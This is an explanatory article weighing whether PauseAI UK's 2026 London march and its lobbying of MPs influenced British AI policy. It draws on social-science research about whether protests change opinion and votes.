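By mid-September ministers were pressing for tougher safeguards and warnings from the industry were growing, according to IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders* (2026). The article also describes a private meeting at Dumfries House, the King's estate in Scotland. The King told senior figures from AI companies that people were "anxiously" looking for reassurance. Yet in the same month Downing Street declined to support a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers wanted.

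If ministers did change their minds in September, the February march is unlikely to have been a main cause. They had also heard similar warnings from scientists, parliamentarians, the King and the protesters outside their own gates.

### Was PauseAI's lobbying more effective?

PauseAI UK has also tried to influence politicians directly, and some of that work left a clearer trail than the march did.

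| PauseAI UK's work | Who took part | What followed | Did PauseAI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter to Hassabis, August 2025 | 63 politicians signed | Google gave the AI Security Institute early access to its next major model | Possibly |
| Film screening in Parliament, October 2025 | Two MPs, one peer and four or five staff | Nothing known | – |
| Westminster Hall debate, December 2025 | Three MPs probably used PauseAI's notes | One MP tabled a PauseAI amendment | Very likely |
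| March, February 2026 | About 300 marchers | National and international press coverage | Yes, with Pull the Plug |

The debate had the most traceable result. PauseAI sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Joseph Miller believes that Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent MPs Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam drew on its notes. Mohamed later tabled one of PauseAI's proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and asked the group for ideas when he had the chance to question ministers. Lake didn't table the amendment PauseAI offered him, but stayed in touch.

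Any MP can table an amendment, but one from an independent MP has very little chance of passing without the government's support. PauseAI knew this and was asking other MPs to add their names. Still, a sympathetic MP who asks for advice is useful to a small group. Miller could name the MP and say what he did, but no one can identify a similar result from the march.

PauseAI's film screening was much less successful, attracting only two MPs. The group showed a documentary about a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed, hoping to give MPs ideas for a British one.

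In an open letter in August 2025, PauseAI complained that the AI Security Institute had not had early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it in November. In his review of the year, Miller called this notable but did not quite claim that the letter caused it.

The order of events is consistent with the letter having influenced Google, but equally consistent with Google having already planned to give early access. Suppose Google had a 60% chance of giving early access without the letter and an 80% chance with it. In 100 such cases, Google would give access 80 times, and 60 of those would have happened anyway, so the letter would be responsible for 20 of the 80, or 25%. If the chance without the letter were only 20%, and the chance with it still 80%, the figure would be 75%.

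The higher starting chance seems more realistic. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both let the institute test models before release, so Google was following its rivals. Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since 2023, and the two announced a closer partnership in December 2025. A company negotiating such an agreement has good reason to share its next model, whether or not politicians complained about the last one.

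Google also faced pressure from TIME's original report, which would have been embarrassing even without the letter's signatures. PauseAI did help turn the story into a political issue, which probably made a repeat less attractive. To settle the question, someone at Google or the institute would have to say when and why the company decided to give access.

The letter accused one company of breaking one promise, and the company could easily put this right. Its signatories could also question ministers in Parliament. The march, by contrast, asked several companies and the government for different things, and most marchers had no more power than any other member of the public.

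### What does research on protest suggest?

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because protests tend to happen when opinion is already changing. If a town has a big protest and then votes differently, the protest may have changed people's minds, or the same anger may have caused both the protest and the change in votes.

Andreas Madestam and three other economists found a way round this problem in 2013. They studied the first big Tea Party rallies, which opponents of taxes and government spending held in hundreds of places across the United States on 15 April 2009. The economists compared counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day, some of which got it and some of which stayed dry. More people turned out in the dry counties, and since the weather has nothing to do with politics, any later difference in voting should come from the size of the rally.

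They found that each additional protester produced between seven and 14 more Republican votes in the 2010 elections to Congress. Members of Congress from places with bigger rallies also voted more conservatively. This seems to be because a large first rally helped local activists find each other, and they spent the next year and a half recruiting their neighbours.

If the same figures applied to King's Cross, 300 marchers would have produced between 2,100 and 4,200 votes. About 28.8 million people voted in Britain's 2024 general election, so this would be at most about one vote in 7,000. Even this estimate is too high, because the Tea Party had a major party's support, friendly television coverage and an election coming up, while no party had adopted either of the London marchers' main demands. Its rallies also took place in people's own towns, where local organisers could follow up afterwards.

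A newer study by Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons is more discouraging. They looked at 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. They compared internet searches, Twitter posts and frequent opinion surveys before and after each movement began, and between areas with more and fewer protests. The protests got people talking online but hardly changed their views or how they planned to vote. The exception was the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which millions of people joined after the police killing of George Floyd. If most national movements had no measurable effect on opinion, it would be very surprising if one march of 300 people did.

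Campaigners often cite a more hopeful finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied hundreds of campaigns since 1900 with Maria Stephan. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the peak. In Britain this would be about 2.4 million people, 8,000 times as many as marched in February.

This "3.5% rule" doesn't transfer well to AI, even for a much larger march. The campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government or win independence from one. A ruler can fall when so many people refuse to cooperate that officials stop obeying and soldiers won't shoot. Altman doesn't need the cooperation of British marchers to train a model in the United States, though he does need engineers, chips and electricity. Very few campaigns reached 3.5%, and most successful ones won with fewer people. Chenoweth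 has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain, where a huge uprising failed in 2011, and has warned against treating the number as a law.

Research by Social Change Lab is closer to the British case. In November 2022 the lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other news could explain part of the rise. The motorway protests were also much more noticeable than the King's Cross march, which held up a bus.

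Social Change Lab's finding about autonomous weapons could help organisers of AI protests choose speakers, but it doesn't show whether a march would change anyone's mind.

In the Tea Party study, the early rallies mattered mainly through the activists they brought together, which gives the organisers more reason for hope. "What seemed like a tiny protest eight months ago was leading to this," Miller told Transformer, and he expected this march to look tiny later too. PauseAI and Pull the Plug could test whether the march had this effect by counting how many of the people who first joined them in February later volunteered or brought friends to the November and December marches. They have the sign-up lists, but neither has published such a count.
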